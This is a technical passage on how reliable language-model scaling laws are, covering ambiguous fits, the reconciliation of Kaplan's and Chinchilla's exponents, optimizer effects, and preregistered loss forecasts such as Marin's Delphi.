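A bootstrap measures how the best fit changes when the runs change. But even for a single set of runs, constants that fit almost equally well can give different forecasts. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) measured it on four published sets of runs: 123 of Hoffmann's, 133 from Meta's Llama 3 models, 149 from a study of models trained on DCLM, a public text collection, and 81 from the open project Delphi.

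For each dataset, they ran the standard fitting procedure from 3,125 starting points and recorded the total penalty of the resulting fit. They then searched for other constants whose total penalty was no higher. Among these, they picked the curves that forecast the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest training compute in the fit, for models with 20 tokens per parameter. The compute predicted to reach the same target loss differed between the two curves by a factor of 14 on the least ambiguous dataset and 146 on the most ambiguous.

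The curves are closer than these factors suggest, because scaling curves are so flat at large scale that a small difference in predicted loss becomes a huge difference in predicted compute. Hoffmann's largest run in this dataset used 3×10^21 operations, and at 300 times that amount the refitted Chinchilla formula gives a loss of about 1.96. From there, a 14-fold increase in compute would lower the loss by only 0.05 nats, or 3 percent, and a 146-fold increase by 0.09 nats. This ambiguity may be tolerable when predicting the loss of a model of a given size, but it is much more serious when predicting how much compute a target loss will take.

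Some of the spread comes from poor optimization. The standard fits had total penalties between 2 and 180 percent above the lowest possible, and the worse a fit is, the more easily other curves can match it. As a rough guide, with 130 runs and ordinary squared errors, the usual statistical test would reject only curves whose totals were more than about 9 percent above the minimum, so it would reject a curve 180 percent above it but not one 2 percent above. More starting points usually help, but on the Llama 3 runs, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than the grid of 3,125.

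To know how far a fit is from the best possible one, Mlodozeniec and Frei needed a method that can prove that nothing better exists. They first rewrote the formula so that raising any of its constants can only raise the predicted losses for the training runs. Their program then works as follows:

1. Take a range of values for every constant, which together form a "box". The lowest values in the box give the lowest possible prediction for each run, and the highest values give the highest.
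2. If a measured loss lies outside those limits, every curve in the box must miss it by at least the distance to the nearer limit. Convert these unavoidable misses into penalties and combine them. No curve in the box can have a lower total.
3. If that total is worse than the best fit found so far, discard the whole box. Otherwise cut the box in two and repeat.
4. Stop when no remaining box could improve on the best fit by more than a chosen tolerance.

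The 2 to 180 percent figures come from this procedure. A variant finds the highest and lowest forecasts among all curves within a given distance of the best fit. In an artificial example with ten runs and a three-constant formula, it certified that every curve with a penalty within 1 percent of the lowest forecasts a loss between 0.120 and 0.239 at 300 times the largest run's compute. Two of these curves differ 75-fold in the compute they predict is needed, so forecasts can remain ambiguous even when the optimization is nearly perfect.

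However, Mlodozeniec and Frei designed this example to be ambiguous. Its artificial losses follow one power law up to a break and another after it, while the fitted formula has no break. They also didn't have enough computing power to certify the range of forecasts for the formula with five constants, so the factors of 14 and 146 come from an ordinary search. The curves it found do match the standard fits, and it may have missed more extreme ones. But nobody has yet certified how wide the range would be if only near-optimal fits counted.

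### Bias in the parabola method

Many laboratories avoid the search over five constants by using another of Hoffmann's methods. They train models of different sizes at each of several compute budgets. For each budget, they plot loss against the logarithm of model size, fit a parabola, and take its lowest point as the best size. The slope of a straight line fitted to the best sizes against compute budget, on logarithmic axes, gives the allocation exponent. Open Athena's web page *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* lists DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Microsoft among the method's users and attributes its appeal to stability and a modest need for data.

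The parabola only approximates the true curve. At a fixed budget, one penalty falls with size while the other rises. If the two exponents differ, one side of the curve is steeper than the other, which pulls the parabola's lowest point away from the true one. The lowest point can also shift when the sizes tested are not centered on the best one. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method is biased even on artificial data with no noise. For the published Llama 3 data, it estimates that the error wastes 6.5 percent of the training budget.

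With Hoffmann's published exponents and test sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from a tenth of the best size to ten times it, the parabola puts the best size 3 or 4 percent too high. The allocation exponent doesn't change if this error is the same at every budget, but it shifts by about 0.005 if the error grows from zero to 4 percent over a thousandfold range of compute. This shift is well below the refit's standard error of 0.018, but more runs would not remove it, and a bootstrap would not reveal it.

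Czech and colleagues recommend a different way of fitting the full formula, in which the computer searches only over the two exponents. For each pair of exponents, simple algebra gives the best values of the other three constants. This works for squared errors in the loss itself but not for the Huber loss on logarithms. Mlodozeniec and Frei say that in their experience the logarithmic version forecasts better, though they offer no systematic comparison.

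### What papers report

A reader can check these things only if the authors describe what they did. *(Mis)Fitting* covers 51 papers on scaling, of which 45 fit a quantitative law. Forty describe how the authors trained their models, but only 28 describe how they fitted the curve, 19 share their analysis code, and 17 provide the measured scores or the models themselves. Most of the papers that give the number of data points behind each law used fewer than 50. If 240 runs give the allocation exponent a standard error of 0.018, 50 similar runs would give a standard error of about 0.04 and an 80 percent interval about 0.1 wide.

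Missing details can make a law impossible to reproduce. When Li and colleagues tried to fit Kaplan's joint formula to several sets of runs, their fits kept giving a single data point as the best amount of training data. They suspect this is partly because Kaplan and colleagues left out so much about their procedure.

The choice of runs can also predetermine the result. Li and colleagues refitted three datasets using only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, and then only runs with at least 22. For large budgets, the first fits gave a best ratio below 18 and the second gave one above 22. Someone who had trained models only near the ratio they expected could therefore take the result as confirmation.

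A trustworthy report therefore starts with a table of every run's model size, training tokens and final loss, including the runs left out of the fit and the reasons for excluding them. It shows how the constants change when those runs are put back in. It names the penalty, the fitting program, the stopping rule and the starting points, and it includes the code, because a written description is unlikely to mention that the code averaged the penalties instead of adding them. Its authors refit the scaling law from scratch on every bootstrap sample.

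A report of a fit should give the exponents to at least four decimal places, even when the second decimal place is uncertain. At 10 trillion tokens, an error of 0.0005 in the data exponent changes the data penalty by 1.5 percent. The extra digits keep the constants consistent with each other, and the standard errors show how uncertain they are. The report should also include the full set of bootstrap fits, because the estimates of the constants are correlated. A reader who combined the separate error ranges for B and β would get many curves that fit the training runs badly.

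Finally, the report should give a range for the forecast at the planned model size. That range should include the fits that match the data almost equally well, as well as the bootstrap samples. If the decision is about compute, the report should give the range in compute, because the uncertainty is much easier to see there than in the loss.

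## Check whether others find the same law

Even a fully reported fit describes only one team's training runs, so another team has to train new models to test whether the law holds more widely. That second team can reproduce the form of the curve, its exponent or its coefficients.

Different teams should get different coefficients, because coefficients depend on the tokenizer, the text and how parameters are counted. The form of the law is easy to reproduce over a short range, where many curves look alike. A matching exponent is more informative, provided both teams have estimated theirs precisely. The best-known disagreement about scaling laws was over an exponent.

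### Kaplan's 0.73 and Chinchilla's 0.50

Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues put this exponent at about 0.50. The difference in recommended model size grows with the compute budget. For the 5.88×10^23 operations DeepMind used to train Chinchilla, Kaplan's formula gives a model with about 820 billion parameters, nearly 12 times Chinchilla's size, trained on only 120 billion tokens.

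Kaplan and colleagues' runs gave 0.88, which would mean 3.8 trillion parameters at Chinchilla's budget. They lowered this to the published 0.73 by estimating how much compute the runs would have needed with smaller batches.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their exponent differed from Kaplan's because of the learning rate. Developers usually lower this rate gradually during training, and Kaplan's team had not matched the decay to the length of each run. Hoffmann's team showed that a mismatch raises the loss, but did not show that it changes the exponent.

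Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* by reproducing Kaplan's result and then removing its possible causes one at a time. They trained models of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, in over 900 runs on two collections of web text. The last column gives the range of the best tokens-to-parameters ratio across their compute budgets.

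| Setup | Allocation exponent, OpenWebText2 | Allocation exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure | 0.86 | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Also match the decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer, with no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

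The last layer of a language model turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when they counted compute, which understated the total by roughly 10 percent for the larger models and 90 percent for the smallest.

The warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. At small budgets, the best number of training tokens was close to that or below it, so small models had to train for longer than they should have needed to finish the warm-up. At larger budgets, where the warm-up no longer had this effect, the best number of tokens rose only slowly and most of the extra compute went into model size. Porian and colleagues instead set the warm-up to one token per parameter.

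The batch size caused a similar problem. At 524,288 tokens per step, the smallest models trained for only a few hundred steps. When Porian and colleagues chose a batch size, a learning rate and one further optimizer setting for each model size, the exponent reached 0.50. They kept the learning rate constant during training, so Hoffmann was wrong that an exponent of 0.5 requires careful learning-rate decay. For the compute used to train Chinchilla, their corrected law predicts a model size within 15 percent of Chinchilla's actual size.

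The share of the gap that each correction explains could depend on the order of the corrections. One extra experiment suggests that the order matters little for tuning. Tuning lowered the exponent from 0.84 to 0.72, close to Kaplan's own adjusted figure, when applied to Kaplan's original procedure on RefinedWeb. It lowered the exponent from 0.60 to 0.50 when applied after the other two main corrections.

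### The same gap from algebra

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reproduced most of the disagreement without training any models. They started from a difference in how the two teams measured model size. Hoffmann's team counted every parameter, while Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, a table with one list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary.

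The size of this table is the vocabulary times the network's width. The rest of the network grows roughly as the cube of the width if depth and width increase together. The embedding table therefore grows only as the cube root of the rest, and a fit to DeepMind's models gives:

total parameters = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3), where N leaves out the embeddings

Pearce and Song put this into the Chinchilla formula and worked out the best N for each compute budget, leaving the embeddings out of the compute as well. The result is no longer a power law. Its slope on logarithmic axes changes with size, as their equation shows when it uses the constants from the Chinchilla refit:

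| Parameters without embeddings | Embeddings as a share of the total | Local allocation exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 0.76 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| 100 billion | 0.2% | 0.51 |

Kaplan's models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. When Pearce and Song simulated models over that range and fitted one straight line, they got an exponent of 0.78, or 0.74 with Hoffmann's original constants. Kaplan's 0.73 was therefore a fair description of small models whose parameters were counted in a particular way, but it was a mistake to extend it to large models.

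They checked the result on five tiny models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. Training every size at the same learning rate raised the 0.49 to 0.58, which supports Porian's finding that tuning matters too.

The same approach explains most of the gap between Kaplan's compute exponent of 0.057 and the 0.155 to 0.178 that the Chinchilla formula implies. Starting from that formula, Pearce and Song left out the embeddings, used Kaplan's model sizes and fitted a loss curve with no floor. They got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069.

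Barkeshli and colleagues found the gap again in transformers with only two layers, trained on passages of 100 tokens. With embeddings included, the best model size and the best amount of data grew at nearly the same rate. Without them, the exponent for size was 0.742, but the exponent for data was 0.386, well above Kaplan's 0.27. The two exponents should add up to 1 if N and compute count the same parameters, but these add up to 1.13, possibly because the compute still included the embeddings. The experiment confirms that counting embeddings makes a difference, but it reproduces only Kaplan's exponent for size, not the one for data.

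### Does a bookkeeping error count against the law?

The corrected results agree on an exponent of about 0.5, even though the teams used different text, code and model sizes. That agreement counts in favor of the law. Changing the definition of a parameter does move the exponent from 0.73 to 0.50, but the choice of definition matters less as models grow. At 100 billion parameters the two counts differ by 0.2 percent, so the two exponents cannot both be right about how fast the best model size grows from there.

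A straight line also fit the data very well when the exponent was wrong. On RefinedWeb, it explained 99.9 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the best model size in Porian's reproduction of Kaplan's result, and 99.7 percent in the corrected results.

Everyone who resolved the disagreement already knew the answer they hoped to reach, which is a reason for suspicion. Like Eddington, someone could keep making corrections until the exponent reached the expected 0.5. Porian and colleagues also tuned their settings on models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, which might have favored that ratio.

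However, the corrections Porian and colleagues made have support that doesn't depend on the resulting exponent. The last layer does use compute. Shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss of small models by up to 0.5 nats. The settings also worked on OpenWebText2, although Porian and colleagues had tuned them only on RefinedWeb. They estimated that perfect tuning at every ratio would have had little effect on their conclusions.

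Two errors affected Kaplan's curve for loss against compute. Poor training made the measured losses of small models too high, and leaving the last layer out of the compute count made their compute look too low. In Porian's experiments these errors almost cancel, so the curve from Kaplan's procedure nearly overlaps the fully corrected one. A team that compared only those two curves would have reported a successful replication and missed both errors.

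### How wrong could Chinchilla's own counts be?

Hoffmann's parameter counts also have problems. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues recalculated the size of 50 DeepMind models from their published dimensions. The standard formula gave a different count from the published one for every model, by 7.4 percent on average and 15.2 percent at most. A modified formula, with five blocks of attention parameters per layer instead of four, matched 44 of the 50.

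The choice of counts hardly affected the fit. For all three sets, the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter and fell by 0.6 to 1.2 for every tenfold increase in compute.

Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying them all by the same number changed the parameter coefficient, A, but barely changed the exponent, α. This is because if every count doubles, multiplying A by 2^α gives exactly the same losses. The best ratio shifts to a new value but stays equally constant as compute grows.

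Adding the same number to every parameter count distorted the fit much more, because 40 million extra parameters nearly double a model of 42 million but barely change one of 16 billion. As the added number went from about −40 million to +40 million, the fitted parameter exponent rose from 0.199 to 0.481. With the refit's data exponent of 0.366, those values imply allocation exponents of 0.65 and 0.43.

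Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla's advice. That is reasonable for the errors they found in the published parameter counts, which are roughly proportional to model size, but it would not hold for every error. Leaving out the embeddings, as Kaplan did, removes a much larger share of a small model's parameters than of a large one's. Subtracting a constant from the counts moves the exponent in the same direction. The study also reuses DeepMind's runs, so it is not a replication with new models.

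### Other text and other networks

Researchers at the AI company DeepSeek reported that the allocation exponent depends on the quality of the text. According to Pearce and Song, the DeepSeek team found that cleaner text favors larger models and suggested that this might explain part of the gap between Kaplan's and Hoffmann's results. The team measured an exponent of 0.578 on OpenWebText2.

Porian and colleagues got 0.52 on the same collection, with a 95 percent interval of 0.49 to 0.54. They suspect that DeepSeek's models saw some of the text more than once, because the collection holds only about 30 billion tokens. This is unconfirmed, but text quality cannot explain much of the older disagreement. On OpenWebText2 alone, the exponent ranged from 0.52 to 0.86 depending on the training procedure, while the exponents for the two collections never differed by more than 0.03 under the same procedure.

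Bigger changes to the data do change the exponents. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial text of increasing complexity. In the simplest text, each token depended only on the one before it, and the more complex texts were generated by a one-layer and a two-layer language model. The law kept the same form in every case, but the parameter exponent fell from 0.98 for the simplest text to 0.55 for the one-layer model's text and 0.50 for the two-layer model's. It was also about 0.50 for real text. The data exponent stayed between 0.46 and 0.55 throughout.

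The training recipe may also matter. Those experiments used maximal update parameterization, which adjusts the initial weights and learning rates to the width of the network. With a standard recipe, Barkeshli's team measured a parameter exponent of 0.35 on real text. With the newer recipe, the allocation exponent was 0.42, so the best amount of data would grow faster than the best model size. However, the two sets of runs also differed in batch size and passage length, and the team calls the evidence preliminary.

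Porian and colleagues cite an allocation exponent of 0.35 for multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler networks without the attention mechanism of transformers. An exponent near 0.5 may therefore be specific to a family of architectures.

Researchers have also replicated the form of the law. *Predictable Scale* (2025) introduced Farseer, a more elaborate formula for loss in terms of model size and data, along with a large new collection of trained models. *Skaling* fits the Chinchilla formula to those models and finds that it explains 99.5 percent of the variation in their loss. A version in which size and data interact explains 99.8 percent, and its error when forecasting larger models is about a third as large. Another team's runs thus support the Chinchilla formula as an approximation but also reproduce its main weakness.

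A replication can fail to recover a law's form because of which runs it includes. If every model has the same number of tokens per parameter, size and data always rise together, and the fit cannot easily separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that when fits of this kind were used to forecast other ratios, the average R² was 0.50 for Kaplan's joint formula and 0.78 for Chinchilla's. Part of the difference came from fits of Kaplan's formula in which the program left two constants at their starting values.

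### Does a better optimizer change the exponent?

The optimizer is the rule for adjusting a network's parameters after each batch. Most of the runs behind today's scaling laws used Adam or its variant AdamW, but some developers have switched to the newer Muon. If Muon changes only a coefficient, it saves the same share of compute at every scale. If it changes the exponent, the saving grows or shrinks as models get larger, and forecasts based on AdamW runs will be wrong.

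*Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports compute exponents of about 0.05 for AdamW, Muon and a modified Muon. To reach a loss of 2.635, AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon and 2.01 times as much as the modified Muon. With an exponent this small, a 1.55-fold saving in compute is equivalent to a loss about 2 percent lower for the same compute.

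Only the coefficient appears to change, but the fitted curves have no floor, which distorts their exponents. The exponents are also rounded, so two reported as 0.05 could lie anywhere from 0.045 to 0.055 and differ by a fifth.

*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) describes a better test, which compares separate Chinchilla fits for each optimizer with a single law that uses the same exponents for all of them. The shared law gives each optimizer its own efficiency factors for parameters and data. Both approaches were fitted to models below 1 billion parameters, then used to forecast results for a model with 1.5 billion. The shared law had less than half the mean squared error of the separate fits, so its typical error was at least 29 percent smaller. Newer optimizers used data more efficiently than AdamW, but used parameters about as efficiently or slightly less so.

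A shared exponent can improve forecasts even if the true exponents differ a little, because a law with fewer constants is less likely to fit noise. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) instead fits AdamW and Muon separately. The parameter exponent is 0.156 for AdamW and 0.186 for Muon, and the data exponent is 0.280 for AdamW and 0.207 for Muon. These fits predict that Muon will fall behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

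That prediction is weaker evidence than it seems. At 20 tokens per parameter, the two formulas give losses of 2.573 for Muon and 2.571 for AdamW. This difference of 0.002 nats is smaller than the typical error of either fit (0.005 for Muon and 0.003 for AdamW). The fits also have different floors, 1.81 and 1.73, although the models were trained on the same kind of text. As in the Chinchilla refit, the floor and the exponents shift together.

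Direct measurements of Muon's compute saving also conflict. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites one result in which Muon matched AdamW with 52 percent of the compute in large-scale training, and another in which the speedup shrank to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. A shrinking speedup would be evidence against a shared exponent, but uneven tuning could also explain it. In Porian's experiments, poor tuning hurt small models most, so if the AdamW runs were less well tuned than the Muon runs, Muon's advantage would look largest in small models and shrink with size.

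*Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) finds a data exponent near 1/3 for seven optimizers, including Muon, in a simplified learning problem, though the coefficients differ. On current evidence, changing a language model's optimizer is more likely to change the coefficient than the exponent, but nobody has shown that the exponents are equal.

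The main exponents from all these comparisons are:

| Exponent | Models and data | Value or range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation | Kaplan's runs | 0.73 adjusted, 0.88 raw | Kaplan and colleagues |
| Allocation | DeepMind's runs | 0.50, or 0.51 in the refit | Hoffmann and colleagues; *Chinchilla Scaling* |
| Allocation | Tuned transformers, two text collections | 0.50 to 0.52 | Porian and colleagues |
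| Allocation | Transformers below 5 million parameters, all parameters counted | 0.46 to 0.58 | Pearce and Song |
| Allocation | DeepSeek's runs on OpenWebText2 | 0.58 | DeepSeek, cited by Porian and colleagues |
| Allocation | Small transformers, newer training recipe | 0.42 | Barkeshli and colleagues |
| Allocation | Multilayer perceptrons | 0.35 | Cited by Porian and colleagues |
| Parameter | Simplest artificial text to real text | 0.98 down to 0.50 | Barkeshli and colleagues |
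| Parameter | AdamW and Muon | 0.16 and 0.19 | *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* |
| Data | Artificial text | 0.46 to 0.55 | Barkeshli and colleagues |
| Data | AdamW and Muon | 0.28 and 0.21 | *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* |
| Data | Seven optimizers, simplified problem | about 0.33 | *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* |
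| Compute, with a floor | DeepMind's runs | 0.155 to 0.178 | Pearce and Song |
| Compute, no floor | Three optimizers | about 0.05 | *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* |

For transformers trained on ordinary text, most of the allocation exponents are close to 0.5, but the parameter exponents range from 0.16 to 0.50. Both can be true because the allocation exponent is β/(α+β), which equals 0.5 whenever the parameter exponent α and the data exponent β are equal, whatever their size. Two teams can therefore agree on how to divide a compute budget but disagree about how quickly the loss will fall. The allocation exponent is the best-replicated number in the table, but it helps theorists very little in explaining the separate exponents.

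### Whole training curves

Most replications compare only the final loss of each run. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared entire training curves in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*. They trained each model for its compute-optimal number of tokens, subtracted the estimated floor from its loss, and rescaled the curve so that both the compute and the remaining loss equaled 1 at the end of training. The curves from models of different sizes then overlapped almost exactly, which physicists call a collapse.

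The Chinchilla formula explains why this could happen. At the compute-optimal point, the data penalty is always α/β times the size penalty. After a fraction x of the training, the data penalty is x^(−β) times its final value, while the size penalty is the same as at the end. The loss above the floor, as a multiple of its final value, is therefore

((α/β)·x^(−β) + 1) / (α/β + 1)

N has dropped out, so the curve is the same for every model size. With the refitted Chinchilla exponents, every model's excess loss a tenth of the way through training would be 1.64 times its final value. This derivation applies to a constant learning rate. Qiu and colleagues found that the curve's shape changes with the decay schedule, but models of all sizes still share the same curve under a given schedule.

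When the learning rate decayed to zero, the curves matched even more closely. For up to the last half of training, the rescaled curves of different models differed less than the unscaled excess loss of a single model did across random seeds. This is partly because Qiu and colleagues divided each curve by its own final loss. A run whose loss is high by chance late in training usually also ends with a high loss, so the division cancels much of the noise.

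Collapse is a demanding test of the power-law form. Qiu and colleagues prove that it can occur only if the best achievable loss, minus the floor, follows a power law in compute. Collapse fails if the floor is badly wrong or the settings are poorly chosen, even if those settings barely affect the final loss. For transformers trained on chess games, the best number of tokens grew as model size to the power 1.02, which corresponds to an allocation exponent of 0.50. Using 1.2 instead of 1.02 made the final losses only slightly worse but visibly separated the curves.

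The experiments used small transformers, with about 10 million to 80 million parameters, trained on chess games or computer-generated images. Qiu and colleagues also tested simpler networks on an artificial problem designed to produce power laws. With a parameter exponent like Chinchilla's, making a model eight times larger only halves the extra loss caused by its limited size. A slow drift in the exponent would be hard to see over such a short range.

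## Test predictions on models outside the fit

A slow drift in the exponent may be invisible across an eightfold range of model sizes, but it should become obvious in a model hundreds of times larger. Forecasting the loss of such a model is also a stricter test than fitting known losses, because researchers can't change the formula, drop an awkward run or choose another range to match a result they haven't seen. An accurate forecast therefore has to come from the law or from luck.

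### How to score a forecast

Loss changes slowly with scale, so even a poor method can predict it to within a few percent. To judge a forecast, a reader needs to know its error, how far it extrapolates beyond the fitted runs, and the error a simple alternative method would have made.

Suppose a laboratory fits a curve to runs of 3×10^18 to 3.3×10^20 operations, then trains a model with 10^23, which is 300 times its largest fitted run. If the losses follow the refitted Chinchilla formula exactly, the large model will end at 2.03 nats. Each curve below agrees with at least some of the smaller runs:

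| Forecasting method | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement on the largest fitted run | 2.41 | +19% |
| Power law without a floor, through the smallest and largest runs | 1.72 | −16% |
| Parabola on logarithmic axes, through three runs | 2.11 | +4% |
| Power law with a floor | 2.03 | 0 |

The parabola's 4 percent error amounts to 0.08 nats, about a fifth of the 0.38 nats by which the loss falls over the whole distance. An error of 0.2 percent would be 0.004 nats, about 1 percent of the fall. If the result were equally likely to land anywhere between the two worst forecasts, it would come that close by chance about once in 85 tries. Even a 0.2 percent error in loss corresponds to an 11 percent error in compute.

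Leaving out the floor also makes real forecasts worse. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports forecasts for the three largest models of an open family, with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters, based on fits to the five smallest. The test was LAMBADA, a set of passages whose last word the model has to guess. Without a floor, the average error was 22 percent, and the forecast for the largest model was 0.50 nats too low. Adding a floor cut the average error to 6 percent. For a second family, trained on text with duplicates removed, the average error with a floor was 10 percent. Errors of that size are unsurprising when a formula with three constants is fitted to only five models.

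All eight models in that test already existed, and a researcher in that position can still try several formulas and report the one that forecast best. Registering the forecast before training the models prevents this.

### The record for loss

The best-known forecast was for GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models that used about 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, then forecast GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began and used no partial results. Extrapolating across such a large gap in compute is impressive, and OpenAI says the forecast was highly accurate. But it gives no figure for the error and has kept the model's size, compute and data secret, so nobody outside the company can check the forecast's accuracy.

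Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models extended prediction from loss to benchmark accuracy. Meta's researchers forecast how much probability the largest model would assign to the correct answers on a set of school science questions, then converted this into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. They extrapolated over a roughly 10,000-fold increase in compute, and their forecast was only slightly too low.

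Outsiders can check more recent forecasts in greater detail. In 2026, Will Held and the Marin project, which develops language models in the open, released a set of models called Delphi. They used the smaller models to forecast the loss of the larger ones. The largest has 25 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens and used 300 times the compute of the fit. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the model card for one of the smaller models, reports that the forecast for the largest, registered in advance, was within 0.2 percent of the actual loss. In the worked example, an error that small would rule out every rival in the table.

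The result may have been partly lucky, since Mlodozeniec and Frei found curves that fit Delphi's runs about equally well but diverge at that distance. It also depends on Delphi's training recipe, which sets the learning rate by formula as runs get longer. OpenAI likewise spent much of the GPT-4 project developing training methods that behave predictably at different scales. These forecasts therefore tested a curve and a recipe together, so a developer who scales up with a badly tuned recipe has no reason to expect the same accuracy.

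Careful tuning also seems to help with small models. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that well-tuned models with only a few million parameters follow scaling laws, although extrapolating from them requires care.

In a separate test, Marin preregistered a forecast loss of 2.252 for a mixture-of-experts model, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reported that the run's loss was lower than forecast, which is a better result for the model but still an error in the forecast. Without a stated range for the forecast, readers can't tell whether the error was larger than the team should have expected.

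Marin's next model of this type was still training in late September 2026. It has 535 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them at a time. Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, compared Marin's own scaling law with TabPFN, a general-purpose program that makes predictions from tables of numbers. They checked 14 measurements taken between about 4 and 15 percent of the way through training:

| Method | Information used | Average error in nats |
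|---|---|---|
| Marin's scaling law | Four smaller runs | 0.058 |
| TabPFN | Four smaller runs | 0.079 |
| TabPFN | The same runs and five early measurements from the large run | 0.022 |

The scaling law scored better when both methods had the same information. The early measurements then improved TabPFN's predictions more than the choice of method did. Li and Liu froze their forecast on August 25 but settled the scoring rules only after the first two results arrived. The 14 measurements also come from one run, so they are much weaker evidence than measurements from 14 separate models would be.

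Li and Liu's other experiments suggest that a simple formula can predict larger models better than a flexible method because its fixed shape supplies information the flexible method lacks. They compared the Chinchilla formula with XGBoost, a standard prediction method that assumes no particular curve, on a collection of Marin's earlier runs. XGBoost's error was about half the formula's for model sizes within the range of the data, but 1.7 times the formula's for larger models. In a second collection, the formula's error for larger models was slightly higher than XGBoost's.

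Scaling-law forecasts have also been accurate outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports a law for models trained on particle physics data. The researchers fitted it to models trained with up to 3×10^18 operations, then trained five larger models, the largest with 113 times as much compute. The forecasts were off by 0.26 percent on average and 0.66 percent at worst. A law that depended on some peculiarity of web text would probably not work on particle physics data.

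### Unpublished forecasts

Companies choose which forecasts to publish, and they have little reason to announce that they misjudged an expensive run. Suppose a company makes ten independent forecasts, each with a one in five chance of looking accurate by luck. There is an 89 percent chance that at least one will look accurate. If the company publishes only the forecasts that do, readers will see a perfect record.

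OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register forecasts for a range of abilities before training large models, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Registration helps most when outsiders can see each forecast before the result and the full list of forecasts afterward. Marin's forecasts came closer to that standard than OpenAI's did, but they are from one project with its own recipes. The public record supports power laws for loss under carefully controlled training, but it doesn't show how often forecasts fail inside the largest companies.

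### From loss to benchmark scores

Users care about downstream performance, which is harder to forecast. OpenAI also tried this for GPT-4, using HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. A model's pass rate on an exercise is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI's formula was

average of −log(pass rate) = a·C^(−k)

where C is training compute and a and k are constants. It registered its forecasts before training finished, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest exercises and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI published a chart for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest exercises.

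Other researchers have found a shorter reliable range. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports useful forecasts of pass rates only when the largest fitted model used at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. Even within that range, the error in −log(pass rate) levelled off at about 10 percent. If the true pass rate were 50 percent, an error of that size would give a forecast of 47 or 54 percent.

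Success on one benchmark is weak evidence about how many tasks behave this way. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. That study found that scores tend to follow a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of loss, such as its exponential. Lourie and colleagues found a close fit for only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent. On the other 28, they found that scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy, showed no trend, or suddenly improved.

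The choice of text for measuring loss could also reverse a comparison. When loss was measured on C4, models trained on a collection called RedPajama seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, than models trained on C4. When loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models seemed better. Lourie and colleagues then compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies. Three showed different trends, although for one of these, BoolQ, this was probably because one study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

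The 39 percent is not an estimate for all tasks or for today's largest models. Gadre's models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and small models may score near chance on a task that larger ones can do. Lourie and colleagues also relied on existing data from two projects, and they say better measurement methods might overcome the difficulty. Their result still refutes the assumption that a smooth fall in loss guarantees a smooth rise in any particular score.

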